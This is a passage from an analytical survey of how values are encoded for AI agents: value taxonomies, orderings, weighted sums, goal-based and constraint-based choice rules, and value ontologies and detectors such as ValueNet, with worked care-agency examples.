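The main advantage of this approach is that people can supply the order by comparing examples, and a designer can then check a function against their answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the agreement between the function and the answers "coherence", which is unrelated to the coherence of importances in a taxonomy. For each person, they calculate the share of comparisons in which the function favours the same outcome as the person did, then average the shares. Suppose ten single mothers each compare Ana with Carla, and nine say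 that Ana behaves more fairly. The printed formula for p1 favours Carla, so its coherence is 0.1. Reversing the formula raises its coherence to 0.9, so asking this one question would have been enough to reveal the error.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that within a society and an area of application, people mostly agree on what a value means but differ in how they rank it against others. This seems reasonable for each uHelp community but not for both together. If ten volunteers from the second community said that Ana and Carla were equally fair, each answer would count as a disagreement with any function that gives them different scores. The corrected formula's coherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.45. A designer might conclude that the formula was bad, when the two communities meant different things by fairness. The taxonomy handles this case better because each community can give importance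 to different properties.

An order also explains less than a property. If a patient asks why the scheduler counts sending the substitute as a harm to her privacy, a property gives the reason, which is that one more person would read her record, while an order shows only that people ranked this outcome lower. A designer could get some of the advantages of both by writing properties and then testing them against people's comparisons.

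### States and actions

Properties like p1 describe states of the world, and in the companion paper Osman and d'Inverno judge behaviour mainly by the state it leads to. If an action results in a state that respects a value, they say that the action and the reasoning that selected it are aligned with that value. This criterion doesn't account for luck. Suppose a carer leaves a patient's record on a bus and gets it back unread. The resulting state respects the patient's privacy, because nobody new has read the record, but the carer didn't respect it.

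Osman and d'Inverno anticipate the objection that their model accounts only for outcomes. They reply that designers can also attach properties to actions, for example that lying is never acceptable. Expressing this condition requires a language such as deontic logic, which has symbols for what is permitted, required and forbidden. Their own examples use only simple propositions about states.

The two kinds of grounding can give different results for the same event. Suppose the scheduler falsely tells the patient that her regular carer is ill, so that she will accept the substitute without arguing. The visit starts on time, the patient is content, and she never finds out. A program that checks only for punctuality and contentment finds nothing wrong, but one with a property for the action detects a violation as soon as the scheduler sends the message.

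Recording how many lies anyone has told in each state doesn't fully capture the ban on lying. If one lie by the scheduler would prevent two lies by carers, the state with one lie is better by that count, so the scheduler should lie. Someone who thinks that lying is never acceptable would refuse. Even attaching a property to the action doesn't guarantee a refusal if the program averages it with other properties, since good results elsewhere can outweigh the lie. The next section discusses constraints, which rule out such trade-offs.

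Orderings can also apply to actions. In the work of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the ranked items can be the options themselves, such as routes a traveller could take, or their consequences, such as the effects of a government policy. An ordering for honesty could place every lie below every truthful message, but because it only ranks the options, a lie would still rank highest if every option were a lie.

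Actions are often easier to observe than their effects, because an agent can record what it does, while the effects may be delayed or hidden. The scheduler can log every record it opens for a carer, but it may never get any data on whether that carer gossiped. Some actions are hard to classify, however. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believed, and a program can check its own stored beliefs but not a carer's.

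State properties also need more than current data. p1 depends on requests and offers over time, so the program has to store them, and someone has to decide how far back to count. A member who helped constantly last year but has been ill since January looks generous over two years and greedy over six months.

### Who writes the properties, and who can object?

Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to discuss and agree on the abstract concepts, while engineers define the properties. They don't expect every stakeholder to have the time, willingness or ability to specify properties formally. Who counts as a stakeholder depends on the setting. In their examples, a company might decide the values of its assistive robot, an elected board of medical staff might decide those of a hospital, and uHelp's users might vote. They also suggest that AI could learn parts of a taxonomy from past interactions,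 with stakeholders approving or rejecting what it learned.

This division of labour leaves engineers to make decisions about values that look like technical ones. For p3, the program checks that the difference between the actual division of tasks and an equal one is below a threshold. Osman and d'Inverno mention two possible measures of that difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the earth mover's distance. Suppose three volunteers have done 6, 3 and 3 tasks. The first measure, calculated with natural logarithms, gives about 0.06. The second, taken as the share of tasks that would have to be reassigned to make the division equal, gives 2/12, or about 0.17. With a threshold of 0.1, the division is fair by the first measure but not by the second. Both measures also treat an afternoon of moving furniture as equal to lending a chair if each counts as one task.

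The volunteer who did six tasks may well want to object, but she would have to know that the threshold exists and understand what it does, and she can't learn either from the label "balanced division of labour". Osman and d'Inverno argue that a taxonomy makes it easier to deliberate about values. This is convincing for the labels, but people probably have to deliberate about properties using examples instead of formulas. The engineers could show the volunteers the 6–3–3 split and ask whether it is fair, just as they could ask the single mothers about Ana and Carla, and nobody would need to read any logic to answer.

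People who supply comparisons for an ordering already take part in this way, but they face a different difficulty if they disagree with the result. One person's answers have little influence on a function fitted to a whole society, and the function may have no single line to dispute, whereas someone who objects to p1 can point to its "greater than" sign.

### The hospital and the fire service

Osman and d'Inverno have also worked with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, which had already adopted four standard values from medical ethics. Three doctors agreed on how to rank them, at least for their own hospital: justice first, then non-maleficence (not causing harm), autonomy and beneficence (preventing harm and doing good). In discussion, the doctors added three values that the standard list had left out or not named separately: cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life.

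In February 2024, the team was developing software to give doctors feedback on how well their decisions matched the four values, and to analyse the hospital's protocols in the same way. The companion paper describes the four values as formally defined but gives only a short phrase for each. The phrase for justice is that benefits, risks and costs should be distributed fairly. A program would have to specify which benefits to count and among which patients, and the same choices caused problems in uHelp.

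The work with firefighters has so far shown mainly how much values vary between places. A fire department in Barcelona supplied some of the values. Osman and d'Inverno report that the values of firefighters in Costa Rica are "categorically different" from those in Catalonia, but they don't list either set. They also don't report comparing any properties with the judgments of the doctors or firefighters.

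A later paper by Osman, Rodríguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, cited by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, is about using simulations to instil an organisation's values in firefighters. Simulated training would be a good place to test grounding because the software can record every state and action, and an experienced instructor can judge whether the trainee acted well. A property that is the wrong way round should therefore show up quickly.

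## Should a value be written as an ordering, a utility, a goal or a constraint?

An agent that can score its options on each value still needs a rule for choosing when different options score best on different values. Programmers mainly write values into that rule as orderings, utilities, goals or constraints, and the same scores can lead to different choices depending on which form they use.

Suppose the care agency is deciding how to look after a patient who has had several falls. Under arrangement A, a carer stays in her house day and night. Under B, she wears an alarm and a carer visits twice a day. Under C, she lives alone and phones when she wants help. The agency scores each arrangement from 0 to 10 on safety and then on the patient's autonomy, which gives A (9, 2), B (6, 6) and C (4, 9). In the table, s(*v*, *o*) is the score of option *o* on value *v*.

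| Encoding | Rule | What people supply | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Take the best option on the top value, and use the next value only to break ties | A ranking of the values, and of the options on each value | Safety first: A |
| Utility | Maximise the sum of w(*v*) × s(*v*, *o*) | Numerical scores and a weight w(*v*) for each value | Equal weights: C |
| Goal | Find an option with s(*v*, *o*) ≥ T(*v*) for every value | Scores and a target T(*v*) for each value | Targets of 5: B |
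| Constraint | Discard options below a floor on one value, then maximise another | Scores, a floor and something to maximise | Safety of at least 5, then most autonomy: B |

Lowering the safety floor from 5 to 4 changes the last choice to C. The agency could defend any of these settings, and each of the three arrangements is the choice under at least one of them.

### Orderings

Under an ordering, a less important value matters only when the options tie on every more important value. This rule is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letters matter only if the first letters match. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) uses the rule to choose which norms a society should adopt.

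Their example is an airport border with seven candidate norms. One lets everybody cross freely, which promotes free movement. The other six promote safety. Three of these require travellers to show an identity card, show a passport or pass a security check, and the other three require a customs form from everyone, from foreigners or from locals. Free crossing is incompatible with all six. The program also avoids redundant combinations, such as the identity card together with the passport.

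A program then turns the ranking of values into a ranking of sets of norms. If free movement ranks above safety, the set of norms promoting free movement ranks above the set promoting safety. Each norm gets a rank from the sets in which it appears, so free crossing comes first and the six safety norms tie for second. To compare any two sets, the program counts the first-ranked norms in each, and counts second-ranked norms only if those numbers are equal. Free crossing alone, with counts of (1, 0), therefore ranks above the passport, security check and customs form together, with (0, 3), and would rank above even a hundred safety norms.

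People only have to rank the values and say whether each norm promotes a value, not by how much. For the care arrangements, they would rank A, B and C on safety and on autonomy. The choice doesn't depend on units, whereas the scheduler's weighted sum led to a different choice when lateness was recorded in minutes instead of hours.

A complete ranking always produces a best option, though it may be tied. For example, if the society ranks safety higher, a set with the passport rule and a set with the identity-card rule tie for first place. Incomplete rankings are harder to use. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) allows a regulator to leave two values unranked, but the program then uses random numbers to decide which of them counts more, so two runs on the same information could recommend different laws.

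The main weakness of an ordering is its rigidity. An arrangement that scored 9.1 on safety and 0 on autonomy would beat A, because a tenth of a point of safety outweighs any amount of autonomy. Finely measured scores rarely tie, so the second value would hardly ever affect the decision. No ordering can select B, which is second on both values.

When two values tie in the ranking, the airport program counts norms instead. All seven norms then belong to one class, and three safety norms outweigh one norm for free movement. The result depends on how finely someone has divided the rules. For example, splitting the security check into a bag search and a body scan would count as extra support for safety.

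### Weighted sums

A utility function gives each option a single number, and the agent chooses the option with the highest number. In a weighted sum, the most common form, a large enough gain on one value makes up for a loss on another.

Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, derive the numbers from a ranking. If v₁ is the most important value, then

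u(v*ᵢ*) = 1 + sum of u(v*ₖ*) over all less important values v*ₖ*

so four values have utilities of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each norm scores the total for the values it supports, and a set of norms scores the total for its members. The program balances this total against the cost of the norms and the number of proposals they represent, using a weight for each of the three aims.

The formula makes each value outweigh all the lower ones together, but several norms that serve the same lower value can still add up to a higher score. In the airport example, free movement has a utility of 2 and safety has 1, so free crossing scores 2, while the passport, security check and customs form together score 3. Serramia and colleagues point out that a program that adds utilities would choose the safety norms for a society that prefers free movement. In an undated paper (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar,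 in *Value-aligned AI*), the same researchers describe the general problem. "Mediocre" norms do nothing for the most preferred values but are chosen because their utilities add up, which the researchers consider inherent in adding utilities.

The airport example doesn't quite establish this, because it counts the values that norms promote but not those they demote. The 2018 model counts both. In its version of the example, each safety norm fully demotes free movement, and free crossing fully demotes safety. If free movement has a utility of 2 and safety a utility of 1, each safety norm scores 1 − 2 = −1 and free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the program follows the society's ranking. Mediocre norms remain a problem when they don't demote the top value but compete with it for something else, such as the budget.

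Serramia and colleagues prove that a sum can also reproduce the ordering exactly if each norm weighs 1 plus the total weight of all lower-ranked norms. The six safety norms then weigh 1 each and free crossing weighs 7, more than all six together. The researchers solve the problem with this sum because standard optimisation software can maximise it without listing every possible set of norms. Seven norms already form 128 sets, and every further norm doubles that number. In the experiments with the 2018 model, the software typically took under four minutes to choose among 5,000 norms, with or without values. The objection to mediocre norms therefore applies only to sums in which lesser values can add up to outweigh a greater one.

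(The proof relies on counting whole norms. If safety could vary by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight would be steep enough, because a tiny gain in safety would have to outweigh the largest possible loss of autonomy.)

With the three care arrangements, C wins under equal weights and A wins once safety has more than 1.4 times the weight of autonomy. B never wins. If safety has weight *w* and autonomy has 1 − *w*, the totals are

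- A: 2 + 7*w*
- B: 6
- C: 9 − 5*w*

A and C tie at *w* = 7/12, where both score about 6.08, and at every other weight one of them scores more than that. Many people would probably consider B the sensible compromise, but the program would never recommend it, whatever weights an agency chose.

A weighted sum almost always produces a choice, because exact ties are rare, but it requires the most detailed information. In the 2018 model, someone has to rate every norm from −1 to 1 on every value. Serramia and colleagues argue that such numbers are hard to supply and can bias the result. People also need to know what the weights mean, which a later section discusses.

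### Goals and value-based plan selection

Ordinary goals represent values poorly because a value such as keeping a patient safe is never finished. A maintenance goal is closer to a value, because the agent tries to keep a condition true and acts again whenever the condition fails.

Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, a 2017 paper, combine this idea with a weighted sum. Their BDI agents have several plans for each goal, and the programmer marks each plan with its effects on the user's values. Each value *v* has a target T(*v*) and a current level of satisfaction S(*v*), which decays while nothing promotes the value. It also has a salience, a weight for how relevant it is to the goal at hand. The agent chooses the plan that minimises

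sum over all values of salience(*v*) × (max{T(*v*) − S(*v*), 0})²

where S(*v*) includes the effects of the plan. A value above its target adds nothing. Squaring makes one large shortfall worse than several small ones, so a gap of 10 counts as 100, while two gaps of 5 count as 50.

In the paper's scenario, a robot chooses dinner for an older person. The four values are equally salient, and each has a target of 100. Current satisfaction is 110 for desire (what the user would like to eat), 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The last column applies the formula to the effects the paper lists.

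| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza from a local firm | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |

(The local pizza's effects on health and sustainability are averages, because the trip is on foot in good weather and by car in bad.)

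Cranefield and colleagues report that their program chose the local pizza. But the frozen meal is clearly better according to the printed formula and numbers, and the local pizza even leaves the total higher than the 9,300 before dinner. Desire is already above its target, so pizza's main attraction brings no benefit. A printed figure may be wrong, or the program may have differed from the formula. Either way, the example is poor evidence that the method makes the choices its designers intended.

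The method favours balanced options. With targets of 5 for the care arrangements, the squared shortfalls total 9 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. If the targets rise to 10, which no arrangement reaches, the totals are 65, 32 and 37, so B still has the lowest. A strict goal would rule out all three. When targets are low, however, an arrangement scoring 10 on both values would do no better than B, and the agent would need a further rule to prefer it.

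Decay solves the problem that values are never finished, but the cut-off at the target lets an agent build up a surplus. Suppose a patient's privacy is at 130 with a target of 100. A breach that lowers it by 20 points leaves it at 110, so the formula gives no penalty. People do treat some values this way. Cranefield and colleagues mention someone who eats birthday cake while trying to lose weight, and Tzeng and Dignum describe a commuter who drives in bad weather and makes up for it by giving up a weekend car trip. But a patient wouldn't accept that a month of discretion entitles her carer to gossip about her once.

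This method requires people to supply targets, saliences, a rate of decay and the effects of every plan. Cranefield and colleagues add a restriction, based on Schwartz's theory, that conflicting values can't both be important at the same time. This is too strong. In the laboratory game that Schwartz describes, some participants rated both power and benevolence highly, although the two lie on opposite sides of his circle. Similarly, a patient who has had several falls may care intensely about both safety and autonomy, and hers is exactly the kind of case the agency needs help deciding.

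### Constraints

A constraint rules out options. If the floor for value *v* is θ, the agent discards every option with s(*v*, *o*) < θ, however good the option is in other ways, and then chooses among the rest by some other rule. Norms often work as constraints. Bench-Capon and Modgil observe that designers of multiagent systems tend either to make prohibited actions unavailable or to give the agent rules it must follow.

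The 2017 norm-selection model has several constraints alongside its weighted sum. Incompatible norms cannot both be chosen, and the total cost cannot exceed the budget. A regulator can also treat norms already in force as fixed. If an airport's rule that everyone goes through passport control is fixed, the regulator cannot choose unrestricted crossing, even for a society that puts free movement first.

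Constraints are attractive because they rule out acts in advance, which a utility function doesn't do. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses an early model by Abel and colleagues in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, and killing three people earns 3 if killing is. The agent can also ask first, and the best policy, which Abel and colleagues call sensible, is to ask and then do whatever the answer recommends. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, by the model's own standard, killing three people is the morally best act in one of the two cases. If the agent had a constraint against killing, it would not need to ask which act is ethical.

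Floors can exclude every option. If the agency requires at least 5 for safety and at least 7 for autonomy, A and B fail on autonomy and C fails on safety. Someone then has to decide which floor to relax first, which amounts to ranking the values. If several options pass and nothing remains to be maximised, the floors don't determine which one to choose.

The choice is also sensitive to where the floor lies:

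| Safety floor | Arrangement with the most autonomy |
|---|---|
| 4 or less | C |
| Above 4, up to 6 | B |
| Above 6, up to 9 | A |
| Above 9 | None |

Moving the floor from 5 to 4 takes away the patient's alarm and her two daily visits, though nothing about her has changed. Two nurses could easily disagree by a point on how safe C is, and that would have the same effect.

Raising the airport budget also makes the program choose more expensive rules, because it divides each cost by the budget before weighing it against other aims. Doubling the budget therefore halves the weight given to cost. In one version of the example, free crossing costs 6 because it might upset neighbouring countries, and a customs form for everyone costs 5. The regulator can afford the form with a budget of 5, but the program chooses a cheaper rule that covers only locals or only visitors, and it chooses the form for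 everyone when the budget is 10. An official who raised the limit only to leave room for emergencies would get more expensive rules as well.

Some constraints also need exceptions. Suppose the scheduler may never open a patient's record to a new reader without her consent, and she is found unconscious. The rule then keeps her medical history from the people trying to save her. Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that agents should be able to reason about the values that norms serve, which could let the scheduler recognise that secrecy isn't protecting this patient. But an agent that can decide to override a norm may also do so when it shouldn't, which the constraint was meant to prevent. A narrow written exception for emergencies is probably safer where the agency can foresee the case.

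### When do two values conflict?

All four rules matter mainly when values conflict, and a program may need to detect a conflict before deciding what to do. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) defines conflict by the effects of an action. An action *a* in a state *s* can raise a value, lower it or leave it unchanged. Two values conflict with respect to *a* and *s* if one goes up and the other goes down, and they conform if both move in the same direction.

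Someone who values both frugality and quality, for example, faces a conflict when choosing between a flimsy table for $100 and a sturdy one for $200, because the flimsy table is cheaper but worse. If the shop halves the price of the sturdy table, buying it promotes both values. The conflict came from the prices rather than the values themselves, just as the scheduler's conflict between punctuality and privacy came from one morning's circumstances.

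Two values conflict inherently if every action that affects either of them, in any state, moves them in opposite directions. Chhogyal and colleagues prove that if two values each conflict inherently with a third, those two always move together. The researchers treat such a pair as a single value, so each value has at most one inherent opposite. A set of values is then inconsistent if it contains both a value and its opposite. The same test can compare the value sets of two people.

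Perhaps few real values have an inherent opposite. The paper's examples are a free market and a regulated economy, and the pro-choice and pro-life positions on abortion. The second pair is doubtful, because free contraception could reduce the number of abortions without restricting anyone's choice. Most sets of values will pass the consistency test, which will not detect everyday conflicts between them.

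The definition also applies to one action at a time, so a conflict between options can go undetected. Suppose the patient's present situation scores 3 on safety and 1 on autonomy. Each of the three arrangements would raise both scores, so the two values conform under every available action. The agency still has to give up some of one value to get more of the other. To find such a conflict, a program has to compare the options, for instance by checking whether the best option for one value is also the best for the other.

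### Are utility functions a bad fit for values?

Liscio and colleagues cite Eckersley's (2019) argument that objective functions are poorly suited to modelling human values, so they store only a partial order of each person's values. This avoids false precision, but an agent that has to act needs a way to settle the comparisons that the order leaves open. The 2018 norm model settles them by chance, though asking the person would often be better.

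Knoks and Slavkovik object to representing moral considerations as a single reward. Going for a run is good for your health and bad for your comfort, while smoking is the reverse, but a single reward allows an act to be good in only one respect. They add that reasons come in different kinds, so we shouldn't expect them to be just numbers that can always be added up. In a standard example from philosophy, someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise was still a reason to go, which helps explain why an apology seems due, and an agent that keeps only a total has no record of the broken promise.

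This is a strong objection to a single learned reward but a weaker one to a weighted sum of named values. An agent that keeps the separate scores can report that it chose C and that C scores five points lower than A on the patient's safety. In *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020), agents combine their users' value preferences and choose actions by multicriteria decision-making, a family of methods for weighing separate criteria. In simulations based on a survey of people's values, these agents did better than the baseline agents on a measure of fairness derived from the philosopher John Rawls. Keeping the scores separate doesn't answer the deeper point about different kinds of reasons, since the agent still adds the scores in the end.

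Tzeng and Dignum worry instead that the more important of two values doesn't always indicate the best action. A parent who cares about the environment might take the children to school by bike and arrive late for a meeting. That could weaken the parent's motivation to support an environmental policy at work, which would have done far more good than avoiding one car trip. As they say, a utility function that scored only the journey would miss this, but so would an ordering, a goal or a constraint. The remedy is to predict consequences further ahead, whichever encoding the agent uses. They also complain that utility functions need a time dimension, so that people can make up later for a lapse today. The decaying satisfaction levels in the pizza model supply one, though perhaps a cruder one than they want.

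Much of the criticism applies to weighted sums and not to utility functions in general. The squared shortfall with its sign reversed is a utility function, and it selects B, which no weighted sum can do. A function that rates each arrangement by its lower score also selects B, giving 2 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. Designers lose simplicity with these functions, because a patient can understand "safety counts double" more easily than a squared shortfall.

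To find out which encoding suits its patients, the agency could describe the three arrangements to them, without scores, and ask which they would want. If most chose B, and the agency trusted its scores, it could rule out every ordering and every weighted sum of the two values. If most chose A or C, it would need more examples, because every encoding in the table can produce either answer with suitable settings.

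## What can a machine infer from an ontology of values?

An agent that stores one weight for privacy and another for autonomy cannot infer that the two are related. An ontology supplies such relations. It is a machine-readable vocabulary with rules that let a program draw conclusions nobody entered by hand.

### Triples, classes and rules

The basic unit is the triple, a statement made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Three triples are enough for a small inference:

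1. *keeping my record private* – is an instance of – *privacy*
2. *privacy* – is a subclass of – *self-direction*
3. *self-direction* – is a subclass of – *openness to change*

A class is a set of things, and a subclass is a set inside another set. A program called a reasoner can therefore add a fourth triple, that keeping the record private is an instance of openness to change. A knowledge graph is a large collection of linked triples.

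OWL, the Web Ontology Language, allows further statements about classes, such as that two classes have no members in common. SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language, adds if–then rules with variables. Neither language includes any knowledge of values, so a reasoner's conclusions are only as reliable as the statements people have written. The second triple follows Shen and colleagues, who classify privacy under self-direction. Any doubts about that choice also apply to the fourth triple.

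### How ValueNet encodes two theories

ValueNet is an ontology of moral and social values, unrelated to the dialogue dataset of the same name. *Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology* (De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano, 2022) describes its modules for those two theories.

The Schwartz module has a class for each of Schwartz's nineteen values and groups them into the four quadrants of his circle. OWL statements restrict each quadrant's attitude and focus, and another relation links each quadrant to the opposite one.

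| Quadrant | Attitude | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Growth only | Personal only |
| Self-enhancement | Growth or self-protection | Personal only |
| Conservation | Self-protection only | Personal or social |
| Self-transcendence | Growth only | Social only |

The Moral Foundations module is simpler. It consists of six pairs, each with one value and one violation, such as care and harm or liberty and oppression. If a program labels an event as harm, a reasoner can look up care as its opposite.

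De Giorgis and colleagues illustrate the inferences with two gallery visitors looking at a painting of Pietro Micca, who died setting off explosives to stop enemy soldiers. One visitor is proud of him and cites patriotism, while the other thinks self-preservation matters more. The ontology classifies patriotism under both societal security and caring, and self-preservation under self-direction. The reasoner infers that patriotism has a social focus and self-preservation a personal one, and that patriotism is opposed to openness to change, the quadrant that contains self-preservation.

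This apparent explanation of the disagreement depends on how someone classified the words. Self-preservation would fit under personal security at least as well. If it were classified there, both visitors' values would fall under conservation, and the opposition between quadrants would disappear.

Patriotism also causes a logical problem. As a form of security it can have only self-protective attitudes, and as a form of caring it can have only growth attitudes. De Giorgis and colleagues conclude that it has both. Their OWL statements allow this only if one attitude can be both self-protective and growth-oriented. If someone declared the two incompatible, which seems to be the point of distinguishing them, a reasoner would report a contradiction. Consistency checks are a common argument for ontologies, but they only find conflicts with statements that someone has written down.

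### From a word to a frame to a value

ValueNet uses frames to find values in text. A frame is a structured description of a typical situation, with roles for the participants. The word "victim", for example, makes sense only as a role in a situation where someone suffers harm. ValueNet is part of Framester, a knowledge graph that connects frames to dictionaries of word senses and to facts about the world.

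The detection method first uses a program called FRED to turn a sentence into a graph, choosing a sense for each word and the frames that the words evoke. A second program then looks up every element of this graph in ValueNet and, where it finds a link to a value, adds a triple recording the link.

*That's All Folks* (De Giorgis and Gangemi, 2023) analyzes a Reddit comment about the theft of Emmanuel Macron's data. The commenter argues that stealing and exposing the data is more dishonest than anything Macron may have done, and more dangerous than voting for a flawed man.

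| Words in the comment | What they evoke | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| "dishonest" | Frame for candidness | Loyalty |
| "expose" | Frame for revealing a secret | Betrayal |
| "act of dishonesty" | Frame for law | Rigor |
| "dangerous" | Frame for a risky situation | Risk |
| "course" (of an election) | The wrong sense of the word | Learning |

Anyone can trace a label back to the words behind it, which makes the mistake about "course" easy to spot and also reveals less obvious problems. "Dishonest" leads to loyalty because it evokes the frame for candidness, which is linked to that value whether or not the person is candid. The label "risk" is even less apt. De Giorgis and Gangemi took this value from lists that describe it as a willingness to take risks, but the commenter is warning people about a danger.

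### Three hundred everyday values

De Giorgis and Gangemi built a knowledge graph of "folk values", such as risk, rigor and learning, because the main psychological theories omit much of what people call values in everyday life. They collected over 350 candidates, mainly from seven web pages, and merged duplicates such as winning and victory, which left more than 300. The graph can cover punctuality, which has no obvious place among Schwartz's values.

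To connect a value to language, the researchers started with its name. A search for "risk" returned several frames, including ones for daring and endangering, and a person chose which were relevant. The software then collected the word senses that evoke those frames, such as "gamble" and "venture". It also gathered related entries from other databases.

The detector was tested on the first 1,000 entries of a Reddit corpus that people had labelled using Moral Foundations Theory. FRED produced graphs for 944 entries, which contain only 306 different sentences because each annotator's labelling of a sentence counts as a separate entry. The detector found at least one folk value in 855 of those 944 entries, or 91%.

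De Giorgis and Gangemi think this provides significantly more information about hidden moral content. But the annotators had assigned a specific moral foundation to only 228 of the 944 entries. The detector found folk values in 220 of these (96%) and in 635 of the other 716 (89%). It can reasonably differ from the annotators to some extent, since folk values such as fitness or punctuality needn't be moral. Still, a detector that responds to nearly every sentence may only be responding to common words, and the study didn't measure how many of the detector's labels were correct.

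### How frame-based detectors compare with language models

Asprino, De Giorgis and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering Values*, compared a frame-based detector with BART, a language model not trained for the task. On 6,075 tweets, the frame-based detector had an overall F1 of 0.44, and the best version of BART had 0.45.

That average gives more weight to common labels, and the most common is "non-moral". When the ten moral labels are weighted equally, the scores are about 0.27 for the frame-based detector, 0.32 for BART and 0.10 for random guessing. The frame-based detector did better than BART on harm (0.50 against 0.43) but much worse on fairness (0.13 against 0.53). It also labelled a tweet condemning anti-Muslim bigotry with "purity", because the graph associates the word "Muslim" with spiritual life. A designer can delete that link, whereas a similar association in a language model would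 be much harder to find and remove.

BART is a weak baseline by current standards. More recent results are mixed on whether training a classifier works better than prompting a larger model. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), a trained BERT classifier scored between 0.38 and 0.80 on different moral labels, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 0.21 and 0.78. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *MoVa* that their prompting method outperformed trained classifiers across several theories and types of text. Neither result is directly comparable with the tweet scores.

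*Explainable Moral Values* (Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2024) presents a neuro-symbolic classifier, which combines logical reasoning with machine learning. A reasoner first estimates how well the roles in a sentence match the roles that ValueNet lists for each of ten values and violations. For instance, a suspect and a list of charges might match the roles for fairness. A machine-learning model then uses these estimates, with or without other information about the text, to choose a label.

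| Information given to the classifier | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Role matches | 0.50 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.49 |
| Word counts and role matches | 0.62 |
| Sentence embeddings from a language model | 0.45 |
| Embeddings and role matches | 0.57 |

Guessing would be right about one time in ten, so the role matches clearly carry information, but that information may not come from the ontology. The language model Mistral-7B wrote all the sentences, and the label counted as correct was the value illustrated by the examples in its prompt. Mistral also marked the roles in each sentence, and the classifiers using only words or embeddings did not have these annotations. Part of the improvement could therefore come from Mistral's annotations. Researchers could test this by applying the method to sentences written by people, with a separate program marking the roles.

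The explanations are also weaker than the accuracy suggests. The intended value was the best match for only 30% of the sentences, partly because many values share general roles such as "agent" and "time". In one classifier, a good match with subversion or harm counted as evidence for care, and the name "John" was a strong clue for several values. Lazzari and colleagues conclude that ValueNet's definitions need refining. These explanations may currently be most useful for finding such faults.

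### Giving value definitions to language models

Another way to combine the two approaches is to give a language model the relevant definitions and let it interpret the text. Yeste and Rosso's study of context and moral knowledge did this with 58 short entries containing definitions, labelling advice and contrasts between similar values. For each text, software retrieved the two entries with the closest embeddings. Adding these entries raised average F1 by 0.013 to 0.030, depending on the model and the amount of context.

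When the retrieved entries were replaced with two random ones, the language model Gemma gained little or nothing, although it did benefit from relevant entries. A trained classifier gained almost as much from random entries as from relevant ones, apparently because it had learned the definitions during training. Retrieving the right entry therefore matters more when prompting a language model than when training a classifier.

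Relevant entries can also cause errors. In one news article, entries about societal security helped a classifier correctly label a minister's argument for immigration. The same entries also led it to treat a topic as a value, as the frame-based detector did, and wrongly add societal security to a sentence about handling irregular arrivals better.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, applied the structure of Schwartz's theory as a strict rule by making a classifier detect a broad group of values before it could assign any value in that group. This didn't reliably improve the results, because missing a group also rules out every correct label inside it. They recommend using the hierarchy as a guide instead.

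*IREA* (2026) retrieves written social norms for a language model to use when it judges a situation. Norms are harder to retrieve than facts because a concrete story has to be matched to an abstract norm. A story about a carer leafing through a patient's file, for instance, may share no words with a norm about respecting confidences. The method improved both the retrieval of norms and the ethical judgments based on them.

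Language models may not organise values the way the theories do. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examined how several models internally represent the six moral foundations. The representations were distinct but related, and their arrangement reflected statistics of the text corpus. The study found no evidence that the models divide the foundations into two groups, as moral foundations theory does, but its test was too small to rule this out.

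Models can also draft graphs. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) prompted two small models to draw causal links among 17 "human values", including "anxiety disorder". A reasoner would not flag that entry, so a person still has to check the list.

### One vocabulary for several agent models

ValueNet mainly helps programs find values in language. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues built an ontology for agents that act on values (*An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering*, 2024) because researchers in this field use words such as "norm" and "alignment" in different senses. Their ontology takes its list of values from ValueNet and adds classes for agents, norms, outcomes and statements. The core has 129 classes, many from DOLCE, a general-purpose ontology.

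The ontology was used to restate three existing models. One, by Montes and Sierra, searches for the settings of norms that lead to the best outcomes for a set of values. The others are Osman and d'Inverno's value taxonomies and the 2018 version of Serramia and colleagues' norm selection. A program could then run the same query on all three, such as which properties of an outcome are relevant to privacy.

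The core includes seven SWRL rules for properties of relations, such as transitivity. Applied to the importance of values, and with simplified names, a transitivity rule looks like this:

moreImportant(?x, ?y) ∧ moreImportant(?y, ?z) → moreImportant(?x, ?z)

If a patient ranks privacy above continuity of care, and continuity of care above punctuality, the reasoner derives that privacy is more important than punctuality. But it must keep each patient's ranking separate. If another patient ranks punctuality above privacy and the two rankings are combined, the reasoner will derive that privacy is more important than itself. The ontology can avoid this because it represents a value system as a statement made by a particular agent.

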